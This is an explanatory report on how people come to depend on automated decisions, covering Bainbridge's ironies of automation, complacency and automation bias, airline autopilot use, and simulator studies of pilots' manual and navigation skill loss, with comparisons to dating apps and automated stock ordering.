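# Human dependence on automated decisions in aviation, online dating and business

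## What does it mean to depend on a machine's decisions?

A person or an organisation depends on automated decisions when they could no longer do a task well, or at all, without the machine that makes the decisions in it. Researchers were studying this dependence in industrial plants and cockpits by about 1980, and the same questions now come up with software that ranks possible partners on a dating app or orders a supermarket's stock. Automation means a machine doing all or part of a task that a person used to do. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the American aviation regulator's design standard, defines it in nearly the same way. A rule that reorders milk whenever fewer than forty cartons remain is automation too, even though it uses no machine learning.

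### Use, reliance and dependence

The mildest relation to a machine is use, which Parasuraman and Riley defined in a 1997 review as voluntarily switching automation on or off. Reliance is acting on a machine's output or leaving a task to it, whether or not that is wise. Over-reliance is following the machine when one's own judgement or a check would have given a better result. Dependence is reliance so great that the person or organisation would do the task much worse, or not at all, without the machine.

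Researchers disagree on how over-reliance relates to dependence. *Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) describes over-reliance as "excessive dependence", so the two differ only in degree. *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors Associated with Large Language Model Use* (De Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between them. Dependence concerns how far a tool has become part of someone's routine, while over-reliance concerns trust beyond what the tool can do. The 119 software practitioners surveyed for that paper mostly described dependence in this sense, and still checked the language models' output.

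It seems right to distinguish being unable to do without a machine from following it when it is wrong, because each occurs without the other. Someone who has forgotten long division depends on a calculator but may never get a wrong answer from it, while a driver who knows the town well can still follow the satnav into a closed road. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), an analysis of real conversations with language models, does not class long and intensive use as dependency as long as the person still functions independently. For an organisation, the corresponding question is whether it has a workable alternative. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes how an organisation may keep the legal authority to stop a system, and physical access to it, but find intervention harder and harder because nothing else can do the work.

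Four measures give some idea of how far things have gone:

1. the share of decisions that people delegate to the machine;
2. how often people override it, that is, replace its output with their own decision;
3. how well they perform without it;
4. how long they need to resume control.

Researchers can easily read the share of decisions delegated and the override rate from logs, but these measure only reliance. A low override rate may mean that the machine is nearly always right or that nobody is checking it. According to *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), reliance may be excessive when people accept advice more often than the system is correct. If 90 of a system's 100 outputs are right and its users accept 97, they have accepted at least seven wrong ones. Researchers can learn more by having people decide once before they see the advice and again afterward, a design that *From Trust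 to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) covers. They can then see when people switch from a right answer to a wrong one and when they reject correct advice, which is called under-reliance.

A person can accept a wrong output without having shown bad judgement. The common definition of overreliance in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) covers any adoption of a wrong output, as well as undesirable delegation. This definition is easy to apply in hindsight, but it also includes someone who followed a machine that is right 99 times in 100 and had no way to check the one wrong answer.

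The direct measures of dependence are how well a person performs without the machine and how long they need to resume control, but getting them usually requires switching the machine off. *Offloading Score* (2026) instead estimates reliance by comparing how a person works with the machine to how they would have worked unaided. The score had a correlation of −0.145 with users' recall of the system they had been working on, so more offloading went with slightly less understanding. However, one group of users combined heavy reliance with good recall, and the correlation is too small to predict any individual's recall. The time needed to resume control matters only relative to the time available. Twenty minutes is fast enough for a stock order due tomorrow but far too slow for a pilot approaching a runway.

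### Which parts of a task the machine takes

"The machine decides" can describe quite different arrangements. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A machine can take over each stage to a different degree. At the choosing stage, it may list options, recommend one, act once a person approves, or act unless a person objects in time.

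| Stage | Autopilot | Dating app | Automatic stock ordering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Sensors measure height, speed and heading | The app records profiles, locations and past choices | Tills and stock records supply sales and remaining stock |
| Analysing it | A computer compares the aircraft's path with the target | Software predicts who will interest whom | Software forecasts demand |
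| Choosing | The computer picks control movements; the crew sets or approves the target | Software picks whom to show and in what order; the user picks whom to like | Software picks the product, quantity and date |
| Acting | Motors move the control surfaces | The user writes to a match and meets them | Software sends the order to the supplier |

The stock-ordering system can carry out all four stages while a person checks only the exceptions. An autopilot also covers all four, within limits that the crew sets. The dating app stops earliest. Its users make every choice of whom to like, but they choose from a list ordered by a recommender system, software that ranks people by a user's predicted interest. A simple count of decisions misses this dependence. The override rate is also close to useless for this kind of system, because users can't override the omission of a profile they never saw.

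A higher degree of automation brings greater benefits when it works and greater problems when it fails, according to undated slides hosted by NASA.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, is a five-page paper mostly about industrial plants, with some examples from the flight deck. Her argument begins with a designer who considers the human operator unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator keeps whatever the designer could not work out how to automate. In practice, the operator has to watch the machine and take over when something has gone wrong.

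Taking over from a machine requires manual skill, which fades without use. An experienced plant operator can move a process smoothly to a new level with a few well-timed adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and the output swings around the target. Bainbridge argued that after a long spell of watching a machine, the expert may have become a beginner again. Losing a skill because a machine now does the work is called deskilling. It is a particular problem because the operator takes over when the process is already behaving oddly and the job needs more skill than usual. Experiments with pilots have since tested this argument.

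Knowledge also fades without use. People quickly recall what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the results. Classroom teaching does not replace that experience. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which their successors would never have developed.

Taking over from a machine also requires awareness of the present situation. Operators of manually controlled plants would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who must take over suddenly has no time to do this and acts on minimal information.

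Monitoring an automated system is no easier. Laboratory studies have shown that even highly motivated people cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. An automatic alarm can monitor the display, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators write down readings does not help much, since people can copy numbers without taking them in. A more basic problem is that firms install the computer because it decides faster and weighs more factors than a person can, so a person cannot check in real time whether its decisions are correct.

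Automation leaves people the rare, hard cases and takes away the practice and awareness that those cases require. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in training.

Bainbridge based her argument on other people's studies and on observation of industrial plants, so it establishes a mechanism but not the size of the effect. She also pointed out its limits. Where alarms are frequent, operators get plenty of practice in ordinary work, and a short period of hands-on control in each shift, or time on a simulator, can preserve some skill. Automation may even help in a crisis. In one study she cited, pilots planned more under autopilot when the aircraft itself had an emergency, perhaps because they no longer had to fly it by hand while they thought. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans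 Out of the Loop*, extend the argument to AI agents, programs that carry out many steps on their own. They contend that long use of these systems wears down the abilities people need to monitor, correct or stop them, which human oversight requires.

### Complacency and automation bias

People sometimes fail to correct a machine because they have lost the skill to do so. They may also never notice the error, which happens in two ways.

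Complacency is watching a machine less closely because it has rarely failed. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) found that it appears when a person has several things to do and the manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. The grounding of the cruise ship Royal Majesty looks like an example of complacency. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) recounts that the ship's automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew did not intervene while the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground.

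Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's advice, or on the absence of a warning, instead of looking for evidence oneself. It produces errors of commission, as when a shop manager approves an absurd order because the software proposed it, and errors of omission, as when the manager assumes the freezer is working because no alert has come. Unlike a complacent manager, who has not looked at the screen, a manager with automation bias may be looking at it but accept the output without checking further.

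In real people, complacency and automation bias are harder to separate, and the 2010 review treats them as overlapping products of how people allocate attention. It also finds that both affect experts as well as novices. Simple practice does not overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias, so telling people to be careful is unlikely to help much. People can also rely on automation too little, like the paper-mill operators Lee and See mention, who rejected automated controllers and lost the benefit of them.

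### How a better machine can let more errors through

A hypothetical example shows how a more reliable machine can lead to worse results. Suppose a machine errs once in 1,000 decisions and the person checking it catches 90% of the errors, so one wrong decision in 10,000 gets through. A better machine then replaces it and errs only once in 5,000 decisions, but the checker, who now rarely sees a mistake, catches only 40% of them. The rate of errors that get through is now 1/5,000 × 0.6, or 1.2 in 10,000, which is 20% higher than before.

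The general rule follows directly. Write *e* for the machine's error rate and *m* for the share of its errors that the person misses. The rate of errors let through is *e* × *m*, and a change of machine lowers it only if

*e*(old) / *e*(new) > *m*(new) / *m*(old).

Fewer errors go uncaught only if the machine's error rate falls by a larger factor than the human miss rate rises. In the example, the error rate fell by a factor of five, but the miss rate rose by a factor of six, from 10% to 60%. If the checker had still caught half of the errors, the rate of uncaught errors would have been the same with both machines.

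There are reasons to expect the miss rate to rise. Human inspectors disproportionately miss rare targets, as *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) notes, and complacency grows with a good record. An economic model by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, summarised in the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, implies that firms must pay people more to stay vigilant as errors become rarer, to the point where a firm may prefer a less reliable system. Dell'Acqua makes a similar argument about effort in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*. In his experiment with 181 recruiters, those with the better AI judged applications less accurately, according to the abstract carried by the Innovation Growth Lab.

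People can let a machine's errors through without being careless. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models a worker who knows the machine's true error rate and checks until further checking is no longer worthwhile. In his example, where an uncaught error takes ten hours to fix, this worker lets through about 0.85% of drafts with an error in them, whether the machine errs in 10% of drafts or in 2%. The worker checks less as the machine improves, so the share of errors missed rises from about 8.5% to about 42%. Quality improves only when the machine is so good that checking is not worthwhile at all. A worker who still checks but believes the machine is ten times as reliable as it is lets through ten times as many errors. The model is not based on human data, and the rate is only approximately constant if the worker searches for errors in a different way.

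In the simple product, the miss rate has to refer to the machine's actual errors. A person who finds 90% of the mistakes planted in a test may find far fewer of the machine's if the same cases mislead both. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) therefore treats correlated errors, such as those that arise when people defer uncritically, as the most dangerous case. The product also leaves out the correct outputs that people override. With the first machine above, a checker who wrongly replaced one correct decision in 1,000 would add about ten errors for every one the checker now misses. Nor does the product account for volume. In an example from *Flow-by-Flow*, a review agency's error rate halves while applications triple, so harmful approvals rise by half.

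### Speed, visibility and who bears the harm

How much this matters depends on what happens after an error, which differs a good deal among the three fields. In aviation, pilots share the danger with their passengers and have little time to respond. They must keep the aircraft flying under control because, as Bainbridge observed, nobody can simply shut it down in the air. Serious errors eventually become visible, but she warned that automatic control can hide a fault by correcting for it until the trend is beyond control.

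A dating app imposes no such deadline, and its user can put the phone away at any moment. Its errors are the hardest to see, because nobody finds out about the partner the app did not show. These errors harm the person searching and the people the ranking hides, but they may never affect the company.

Business decisions vary widely in how easily errors can be noticed and who bears the harm. A bad stock order costs the firm money, but empty shelves or unsold goods reveal the mistake, and there are usually hours or days to correct it. When software turns down a loan, the applicant bears the harm, and the bank later sees which approved borrowers default but not which rejected applicants would have repaid. In Lijo's model, too, the person harmed by an uncaught error is often not the person who skipped the check. Findings on how slowly pilots resume control are a poor guide to dating apps, where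 nobody has to take over quickly. Bainbridge's point about unused skill could hold in all three fields because it depends on practice rather than speed.

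## How much of a flight does automation fly?

Airline pilots usually fly the take-off and landing by hand and leave almost everything in between to the autopilot. The autopilot is one of several automatic systems on an airliner, and the crew can use some of them without the others. With the autopilot off, a pilot may still have one computer setting the engine thrust and another calculating where to point the nose.

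### What each system does

The flight director is a display that shows the pilot which way to steer to stay on the intended path, usually with a pair of bars on the main flight screen, but it does not steer the aircraft itself. Crews use these cues either to fly by hand or to check on the autopilot, according to a definition in the Federal Register (1997), the US government's official journal. The autopilot, as the FAA (1997) defines it, controls the aircraft's pitch (nose up or down), roll (banking) and, in some cases, yaw (nose left or right). The autothrottle, or autothrust, sets the engine thrust.

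Crews use a computer called the flight management system to plan the route, navigate and track the flight's progress. It can also send its route to the autopilot. The FAA's *Automated Flight Control*, a training chapter for pilots of light aircraft, explains that an autopilot can either hold a heading and altitude by itself or follow a course from the navigation system. Airline crews use it both ways.

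Flight envelope protection stays active in normal operation even when a pilot is flying by hand. The envelope is the range of speeds, angles and loads within which the aircraft flies safely. On a fly-by-wire aircraft, the pilot's controls send electrical signals to computers, which move the control surfaces and can limit a command that would stall the aircraft or bank it too steeply.

*Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016), an audit by the US Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, distinguishes four levels of automation. In full auto-flight, the autopilot and autothrottle follow the programmed route. In tactical auto-flight, both stay on, but the pilots enter changes of heading, speed and altitude on a panel. At the level labeled manual, the pilot steers by following the flight director, with the autothrottle still on. The autopilot, autothrottle and flight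 director are all off only at the fourth level.

An ordinary flight passes through the first three levels. The crew load the route at the gate, and one pilot takes off by hand, following the flight director. The FAA does not allow the autopilot below 500 feet after take-off unless it has approved a lower height for the aircraft. Once the autopilot is on, it follows the programmed route until an air traffic controller asks for a new heading or altitude, which the crew then enter. On the approach, most pilots disconnect the autopilot at around 1,000 feet and land by hand. In thick fog the autopilot may land the aircraft.

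Automated take-off is an old idea, though airlines have not made a practice of it. According to *How long do pilots really spend on autopilot?* (Barry, 2018), a US Air Force crew crossed the Atlantic some seventy years earlier without touching the controls between the runway in Newfoundland and the landing in England.

### Which decisions stay with the crew

The crew make a small number of large decisions, such as whether to fly around a storm, when to lower the flaps and landing gear, and whether to land or climb away for another attempt. They also choose which automatic systems to use and what targets to give them, and they delegate a very large number of small control decisions to those systems.

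*Flightpath Management* (2022), the FAA's guidance to airlines, says that the pilot flying is always controlling the aircraft, whether the automatic systems are on or off. Under this guidance, the pilots are responsible for the flight path at all times, and each of them should be fully capable of flying the aircraft by hand. The FAA had already explained in the Federal Register (1999) that it traditionally certified autopilots as conveniences that reduce workload and do not relieve the crew of any responsibility. However, an airline can comply with most of the 2022 guidance while its pilots rarely fly by hand.

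### The share of flight time

According to an often-quoted FAA estimate, crews use automation for 90% of flight time. The estimate comes from the Inspector General's 2016 audit and is now more than ten years old. The same audit found that the FAA had no method for determining how often pilots flew by hand.

Barry, at Cranfield University in England, measured this using a year of recorded data from one airline's fleet of Airbus A319s. The sample covered about 14,000 mostly short flights, averaging just under 72 minutes in the air. On nearly 80% of them, the autopilot was off for only about four minutes, counting the time after take-off and before landing together. On 95% of flights, it was off for less than seven minutes and twenty seconds.

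Four minutes of hand flying is about 6% of an average flight in this sample, so the autopilot flew the other 94%. On an eight-hour flight, the same four minutes would be less than 1%. How much practice a pilot gets depends on the minutes rather than the percentage. A pilot who makes four flights a week and takes the controls on half of them would get only about eight minutes of hand flying a week, much of it with the flight director and autothrottle on.

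Barry's data come from a single fleet, and other airlines may use the autopilot quite differently. The data are still better evidence than the FAA's estimate, because the aircraft recorded the autopilot's status directly.

### What pilots reported

The main source on differences between airlines is *Aircraft Handling and Manual Flying Skills* (2020), a survey by the International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body. IATA sent 42 questions to more than 8,000 people in the industry, and 5,650 pilots responded.

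In answer to one survey question, pilots gave the percentage of their approaches that they flew with limited automation. Of the 3,276 who answered about the autopilot, 614 (19%) flew no approaches with it off, and 526 (16%) flew all their approaches with it off. Of 3,155 pilots, 1,375 (44%) never flew an approach with both the autopilot and the autothrottle off, and 1,650 of 3,113 (53%) never flew one with the flight director off as well.

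The answers about the autopilot alone are hard to interpret. Most approaches end with a hand-flown landing, so a pilot who disconnects at 1,000 feet every time could reasonably answer either 0% or 100%. The last figure is more informative because a pilot has to deliberately switch off all three systems. About half of respondents never switched off all three on an approach.

These pilots were volunteers, not a random sample, and 42% of them did not answer the question about the autopilot on approaches. The rest probably cared more than most pilots about hand flying. When IATA asked whether practising it was becoming less important, 3,111 of 3,778 chose "never". This could bias the figures in either direction, because enthusiasts may fly by hand more than their colleagues but may also be readier to complain about airlines that stop them.

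The regional imbalance is easier to assess. IATA acknowledged that several regions had supplied fewer pilots than expected. The table compares each region's share of respondents with its airlines' share of world flights in 2025, estimated from the accident counts and rates in IATA's annual safety figures (2026). The last column gives the share of pilots who said their airline's policy allowed and supported manual flying without limitations.

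| Region | Share of respondents | Share of world flights, 2025 | Manual flying allowed without limitations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 30% | 22% | 57% |
| Middle East and North Africa | 26% | 5% | 13% |
| Asia-Pacific | 20% | 17% | 29% |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 13% | 7% | 38% |
| North America | 4% | 25% | 55% |
| Africa | 4% | 2% | 38% |
| North Asia | 2% | 16% | 31% |
| Commonwealth of Independent States | 1% | 4% | 25% |

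The Middle East and North Africa had by far the most restrictive policies and about five times as many respondents as their share of flights would justify. North America, where policies were among the most permissive, had only 224 respondents. Across the whole survey, 36% of pilots reported no limitations. Weighting the regions by their flights raises that figure to roughly 42%. This correction is rough, since it relies on 111 answers from North Asia and 67 from the Commonwealth of Independent States, and it doesn't correct for self-selection within each region. But it suggests that the published totals make airlines look somewhat more restrictive than they are.

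### Why airlines restrict manual flying

Airline policies on automation differ widely, even within Europe. According to *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), a bulletin from the European Union's aviation regulator, EASA, they range from requiring full automation except during take-off and landing to encouraging pilots to disconnect it whenever possible below a certain altitude. In IATA's survey, 1,238 of 4,044 pilots worked under a policy of engaging the autopilot as soon as possible and disengaging it as late as possible. More than half of them were based in the Middle East and North Africa. Some airlines let pilots switch off the autopilot but not the autothrottle. Others ban "raw data" approaches, in which the pilot flies from the basic instruments without a flight director.

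Airspace rules are one reason automation flies so much of a flight. Above 29,000 feet, airliners may fly 1,000 feet apart vertically, where the minimum used to be 2,000. The closer spacing lets more of them use fuel-saving altitudes, but crews must use the autopilot there to hold their altitude precisely. This rules out most hand flying in the cruise. Of the 3,778 pilots who answered IATA's question on recent experience, only 168 had flown by hand at high altitude.

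Lower down, airports have been replacing older arrival and departure routes with ones that aircraft follow by satellite navigation. The FAA had introduced more than 1,550 such procedures by the 2016 audit, and the auditors expected pilots to have even fewer opportunities to fly by hand. The change also makes crews more dependent on satellite signals. Reported incidents of GPS spoofing, in which someone transmits false position signals, rose 193% between 2023 and 2025, according to IATA's 2026 release.

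Pilots also worry about flight data monitoring. Airlines analyse recordings from their aircraft to find safety problems, such as an approach that was too fast, and hand flying tends to produce more small deviations than the autopilot. Several pilots told IATA that their airline used these data to punish people. One wrote that managers would deal punitively with any incident in manual flight if automation had been an option. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) describes the same fear in a survey of just over 20 airlines' training managers and chief pilots. These comments come from people who chose to make them, so they do not show how common punishment is. Even so, a written policy that encourages manual flying may have little effect if pilots expect trouble for following it.

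Airlines could just as well use the recordings to support more practice. Barry's measurement came from this kind of data, and IATA recommended that airlines use it to monitor pilots' manual flying without penalizing them. Yet 30% of the airlines in the 2025 survey admitted that they had limited knowledge of how well their pilots flew by hand.

Workload is probably the best reason to limit hand flying. When one pilot flies by hand, the other has to operate the panel as well as watch the flight path and talk to controllers. Many pilots in IATA's survey said this burdened the monitoring pilot in particular. The survey's most common reasons for choosing not to fly by hand were bad weather (1,620 mentions) and poor visibility (1,417), followed by traffic (700) and fatigue (567). Airlines' restrictions, as pilots described them, also mainly concerned weather and visibility but put less emphasis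 on traffic and fatigue.

If they lost track of the situation, 79% of the 3,452 pilots who answered would also prefer to leave the automation on until they had recovered their awareness. Nearly all of those who gave a reason cited workload. Fewer than 6% cited a lack of confidence in their own flying, though pilots may be reluctant to admit to that. On a separate question, 37% said they had at some time hesitated to disengage the autopilot, for reasons including fatigue, company policy and lack of practice.

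The two regulators weigh these considerations differently. In its 2022 guidance, the FAA asks airlines to identify suitable opportunities to fly manually on ordinary flights. EASA also encourages manual flying "when feasible", but notes that the FAA's text could allow a lot of it and wants airlines to assess the conditions carefully first. Neither document is binding.

### What automation has done for safety

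Airlines adopted these systems for safety as well as to save fuel and effort. An autopilot holds a path more precisely than a tired person can, and it lets both pilots pay more attention to navigation, other traffic and the state of the aircraft. For these reasons, EASA credits automation with contributing substantially to safety.

Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents 1958-2025* sorts passenger and cargo jets into four generations by their technology. The first had dials and early autopilots. The second had more elaborate autopilots and autothrottles. The third, from 1980, introduced electronic displays and flight management systems. The fourth began in 1988 with the Airbus A320 and added fly-by-wire controls with flight envelope protection.

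From 1958 to 2025, fourth-generation aircraft had a 91% lower rate of fatal accidents from loss of control in flight than third-generation aircraft. This is a large benefit because loss of control caused more fatal accidents than anything else over the last 20 years. In the ten years to 2025, the fourth generation had no fatal accidents of this type, while the third had about 0.06 per million flights. For fatal accidents of every type, the rate was 0.04 per million flights for the fourth generation and 0.14 for the third.

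Accidents have also become rare by IATA's figures, which use a broader definition of an accident and include propeller aircraft. There were 51 accidents in 38.7 million flights in 2025, a rate of 1.32 per million, and eight of them were fatal. None involved loss of control in flight, and 2020 was the only earlier year without such an accident. The overall rate was lower than the 1.42 of 2024 but slightly above the five-year average of 1.27. The rate in 2016 was 1.61, according to IATA's *2025 Full Year Accident Update* (2026).

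### What the comparison of generations cannot separate

The 91% figure compares aircraft that flew partly in different periods. Third-generation jets entered service eight years earlier, and most fourth-generation flights are recent, so the fourth-generation jets have benefited more from better training and regulation. Airbus credits both. The ten-year rates are a fairer comparison because they cover the same years for both generations. The gap remains, but it is based on a small number of accidents.

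The two generations of aircraft were not necessarily flown by the same airlines. In 2025, IATA's member airlines had 0.72 accidents per million flights and non-members 3.09, a larger gap than the one between the generations. Some of that gap reflects the type of aircraft, as propeller aircraft had about four times the accident rate of jets. But large differences remain among jets alone. Over five years, the rate was 0.14 per million flights for airlines based in North Asia and 5.37 for those based in Africa. If airlines with weaker training or maintenance tend to fly older models, a comparison of generations will attribute part of the difference between airlines to the technology. Neither Airbus nor IATA publishes rates for the two generations within the same airlines, which would help separate the effect of the technology from that of the airline.

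Aircraft age also distorts Airbus's hull-loss rates. A hull loss is an accident that leaves the aircraft destroyed or not worth repairing. An old aircraft is worth less, so the same damage can count as a hull loss on an old jet but not on a new one. This exaggerates the gap between the ten-year rates, which are 0.10 per million flights for the newer generation and 0.44 for the older one. It does not affect the figures for fatal accidents.

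As a manufacturer, Airbus also has an interest in the result. All its current models belong to the fourth generation, and they made 79% of that generation's flights in 2025. It places the Boeing 737 MAX, a competitor still in production, in the third. The grouping has a technical basis, since the 737 lacks the fly-by-wire protection in question, but the comparison is partly between Airbus and its main rival. Airbus also left the Air India Boeing 787 crash of June 2025 out of its statistics because investigators had not yet established the cause. The crash was the year's only fatal accident involving a fourth-generation jet, and including it would raise the year's fatal accident rate for all jets from 0.09 to about 0.11 per million flights. It would not necessarily change the loss-of-control figure, because Airbus describes the crash as following a loss of engine thrust.

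Both generations have autopilots, autothrottles and flight management systems, so the comparison does not measure what the autopilot contributes. The main difference Airbus credits is envelope protection, which also works when the pilot is flying by hand. The 91% figure is therefore reasonable evidence for automation that limits the consequences of a pilot's mistake, but it is no reason for an airline to forbid pilots to switch off the autopilot on a clear day.

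## Do pilots lose skills when automation flies?

Airline pilots who rarely fly without automation can usually still control an aircraft by hand, but less precisely than pilots with more recent practice. They have more trouble with the mental tasks that automation usually handles, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position and working out which instrument has failed. Bainbridge's warning that an expert who only watches a machine may become a beginner again therefore applies more to these mental tasks than to manual control.

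Nearly all the evidence comes from simulators, and most of it compares different pilots at one point in time. Such comparisons can show which pilots fly worse, but not whether their skills have declined.

### Steering and scanning the instruments

Hand-eye control means moving the controls to hold the intended path. Scanning means checking the displays of speed, height, heading and attitude often enough to catch a drift early. A flight director makes scanning less necessary because the pilot can follow its bars. Pilots therefore practise scanning most when they fly on raw data, with the flight director off.

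*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested both skills in 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours. All 16 had trained extensively in raw-data flying early in their careers, but only two still practised it at least sometimes. In a NASA simulator, the pilots flew an arrival, an approach and a missed approach (the climb away after abandoning a landing). The researchers counted an error when a pilot strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed, more than 300 feet from an assigned height, or far enough off course for the needle to reach the end of its scale.

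During the arrival, pilots missed 8% of the speed assignments with the autopilot on, 23% when they steered by the flight director and 15% on raw data. These differences were not statistically significant. On the raw-data approach, two of the 16 pilots drifted off the radio beam that marks the descent to the runway, and there was one deviation from the beam that marks the runway's centre line. The pilots quickly noticed and abandoned the landing.

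Pilots did worse on the missed approach. According to the paper's table, they missed 12 of 32 speed assignments when flying on raw data and 2 of 32 when flying with the flight director. The paper's text reverses these figures, but the table is more likely to be right because raw data is harder to fly on.

Casner and colleagues concluded that control and scanning were mostly intact. That seems fair for the arrival and the approach, but pilots missed more than a third of the speeds in a missed approach, which is a substantial weakness. Because only two pilots practised raw-data flying, the experiment could hardly have detected a benefit from practice.

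Ebbatson (2009), in *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, gave airline pilots a difficult manual flying task and had a qualified examiner grade them. He also analysed how often and how quickly they moved the controls, since a record of the flight path alone may not distinguish a pilot who makes a few smooth movements from one who makes constant corrections. The examiner judged a significant proportion of the pilots to be poor. Their performance, including their speed control, depended on how much they had recently flown by hand rather than on their longer-term manual experience.

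The largest experiment, reported in Haslbeck and Hoermann's *Flying the Needles* (2016), had a similar result. It tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on a raw-data approach. Long-haul pilots did worse than short-haul pilots, and this difference predicted performance better than any other factor examined. Recent practice mattered more than total flying hours, hours on the aircraft type or years since flight school.

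Long-haul pilots may make only a few flights a month, so some may do no more hand flying in a month than a short-haul pilot does in a week. However, the pilots were not randomly assigned to long-haul or short-haul flying, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The comparison also cannot separate the effect of automation from the effect of making fewer landings.

Recordings of ordinary flights add a little evidence. In late 2025, Sunjoo Advani, president of International Development of Technology, presented data from one airline outside Europe. According to Halldale, 25 to 30% of its pilots began to use a lot of rudder after disconnecting the autopilot on approach. The rudder swings the nose left or right, and an airliner normally needs little of it at that stage. The landings that followed were not necessarily bad. Advani also described a senior examiner who struggled to fly straight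 and level when the fly-by-wire computers gave much less help than usual. Halldale's article does not say how many pilots the airline's data covered or compare them with pilots who fly by hand more often. The rudder use could come from poor training as easily as from the autopilot.

### Keeping track of the flight and diagnosing faults

Without a flight management system, pilots have to work out where the aircraft is, decide what comes next and reset the navigation equipment at each point on the route. In 1971, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer published an experiment in which they trained pilots to proficiency and retested them after four months without flying. Control skills lasted well, but these thinking skills deteriorated significantly. Casner and colleagues asked whether pilots who fly regularly but leave the thinking to computers show the same pattern.

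They had the 16 pilots navigate by radio beacons, without the flight management computer. None of the pilots had been practising this, yet 15 of them tuned the beacon correctly, so they had not forgotten how to work the equipment. Their difficulties came later:

- Four pilots read an altitude from the chart, said it aloud and then failed to descend to it.
- Seven got the missed approach point wrong.
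- Six flew the wrong heading after abandoning the landing.
- Three descended below the lowest height that the procedure allowed.

Only one pilot completed the whole exercise without an error.

The researchers also introduced three instrument faults after secretly disabling the system that normally warns of them. The table gives counts out of 16 pilots.

| Fault | Said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Identified the fault | Consequence |
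|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagged | 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 strayed from their assigned height |
| Heading indicator was off | 15 | 10 | 9 | 6 strayed from their assigned heading |
| All airspeed readings were wrong | 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 set off the stall warning |

Pilots nearly always noticed a problem, but about a third did not compare the faulty altimeter or heading indicator with the working ones elsewhere in the cockpit. The airspeed fault was harder because no airspeed reading was reliable. At the first stall warning, 14 pilots lowered the nose, but only five added thrust. Half the pilots resolved the problem after at most two warnings, and the rest after four to 13. Pilots who had practised puzzling instrument readings in their airline's recurrent training did no better, perhaps because that training covers only a few familiar faults.

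About every two minutes during the normal parts of the flights, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. They were thinking about something else 20% of the time with the flight management computer and 5% of the time without it. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that whether pilots keep their navigation skills depends on whether they follow along while the computer navigates.

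This explanation is plausible, but naturally inattentive pilots would produce the same correlation without having lost any skill. With only 16 pilots, the true correlation with navigation errors could be from about 0.1 to 0.8. The study also had no comparison group of pilots who still navigated by beacons. The errors show that these pilots were weak at the task, and the researchers inferred from the pilots' early training that they had once been better.

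### Pilots who stopped flying altogether

Studies of pilots who have been away from work can show which skills fade fastest without use, but they cannot measure how using an autopilot affects skill. Pilots who are away for a year lose practice in everything, while those who spend the year flying with the autopilot on still talk to controllers, read charts and program the flight management system. The practice they lose is mainly in hand flying and in the thinking that computers do for them.

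*Cognitive Skill Degradation* (Lubold, Finseth and colleagues, 2024) compared eight pilots with recent airline experience, eight who had been away for 6 to 12 months and eight who had been away for 12 to 24 months. The researchers did the study at the aerospace company Honeywell, with funding from the FAA. Half of each group flew an Airbus A320 simulator and half a Boeing 737 simulator. Each pilot made one ordinary flight from Phoenix to Los Angeles, divided into seven scenarios. After each scenario, the researchers interviewed the pilots about what they had looked at, done and expected.

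| Scenario | What the researchers observed |
|---|---|
| Reviewing the flight plan | Two pilots from the group away longest could not fully recall their rule of thumb for fuel |
| Preparing the flight deck | 737 pilots who had been away took about nine minutes longer |
| Taking off and climbing | Three pilots from the group away longest forgot to switch on the flight director |
| Climbing 4,000 feet in two minutes at a controller's request | The group away longest took 5 to 8 seconds longer to act |
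| Entering a holding pattern | Half of all the pilots programmed it wrongly |
| Descending under a speed restriction | All the pilots met the height restrictions, but those away longest seemed to need more effort |
| Approaching and landing | All 24 landed from stable approaches, though two who had been away forgot to call for the landing checklist |

The clearest losses were in knowledge of the automation itself. Pilots who had been away were less sure how the flight management system, autopilot, autothrottle and flight director worked together. They often knew what information they wanted but not which page it was on. But they still knew how the aircraft behaved, what a standard climb or approach looked like and where the high ground was around Phoenix. Their ability to gather information, combine it and make estimates seemed to fade more than their ability to predict, plan and communicate.

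Too much autopilot use is unlikely to have caused this pattern, because pilots who use the automation every day practise the knowledge that faded here. One A320 pilot who had been away for over a year could not work out what the automation was doing, so he disconnected it and flew by hand.

Time away from flying does not explain the errors with the holding pattern either. Three of the eight current pilots programmed it wrongly, as did six of those away for 6 to 12 months and three of those away longest. Three pilots realised their mistake only while explaining to the interviewer how they had checked the entry. They said that on a real flight they would expect the other pilot to catch the mistake.

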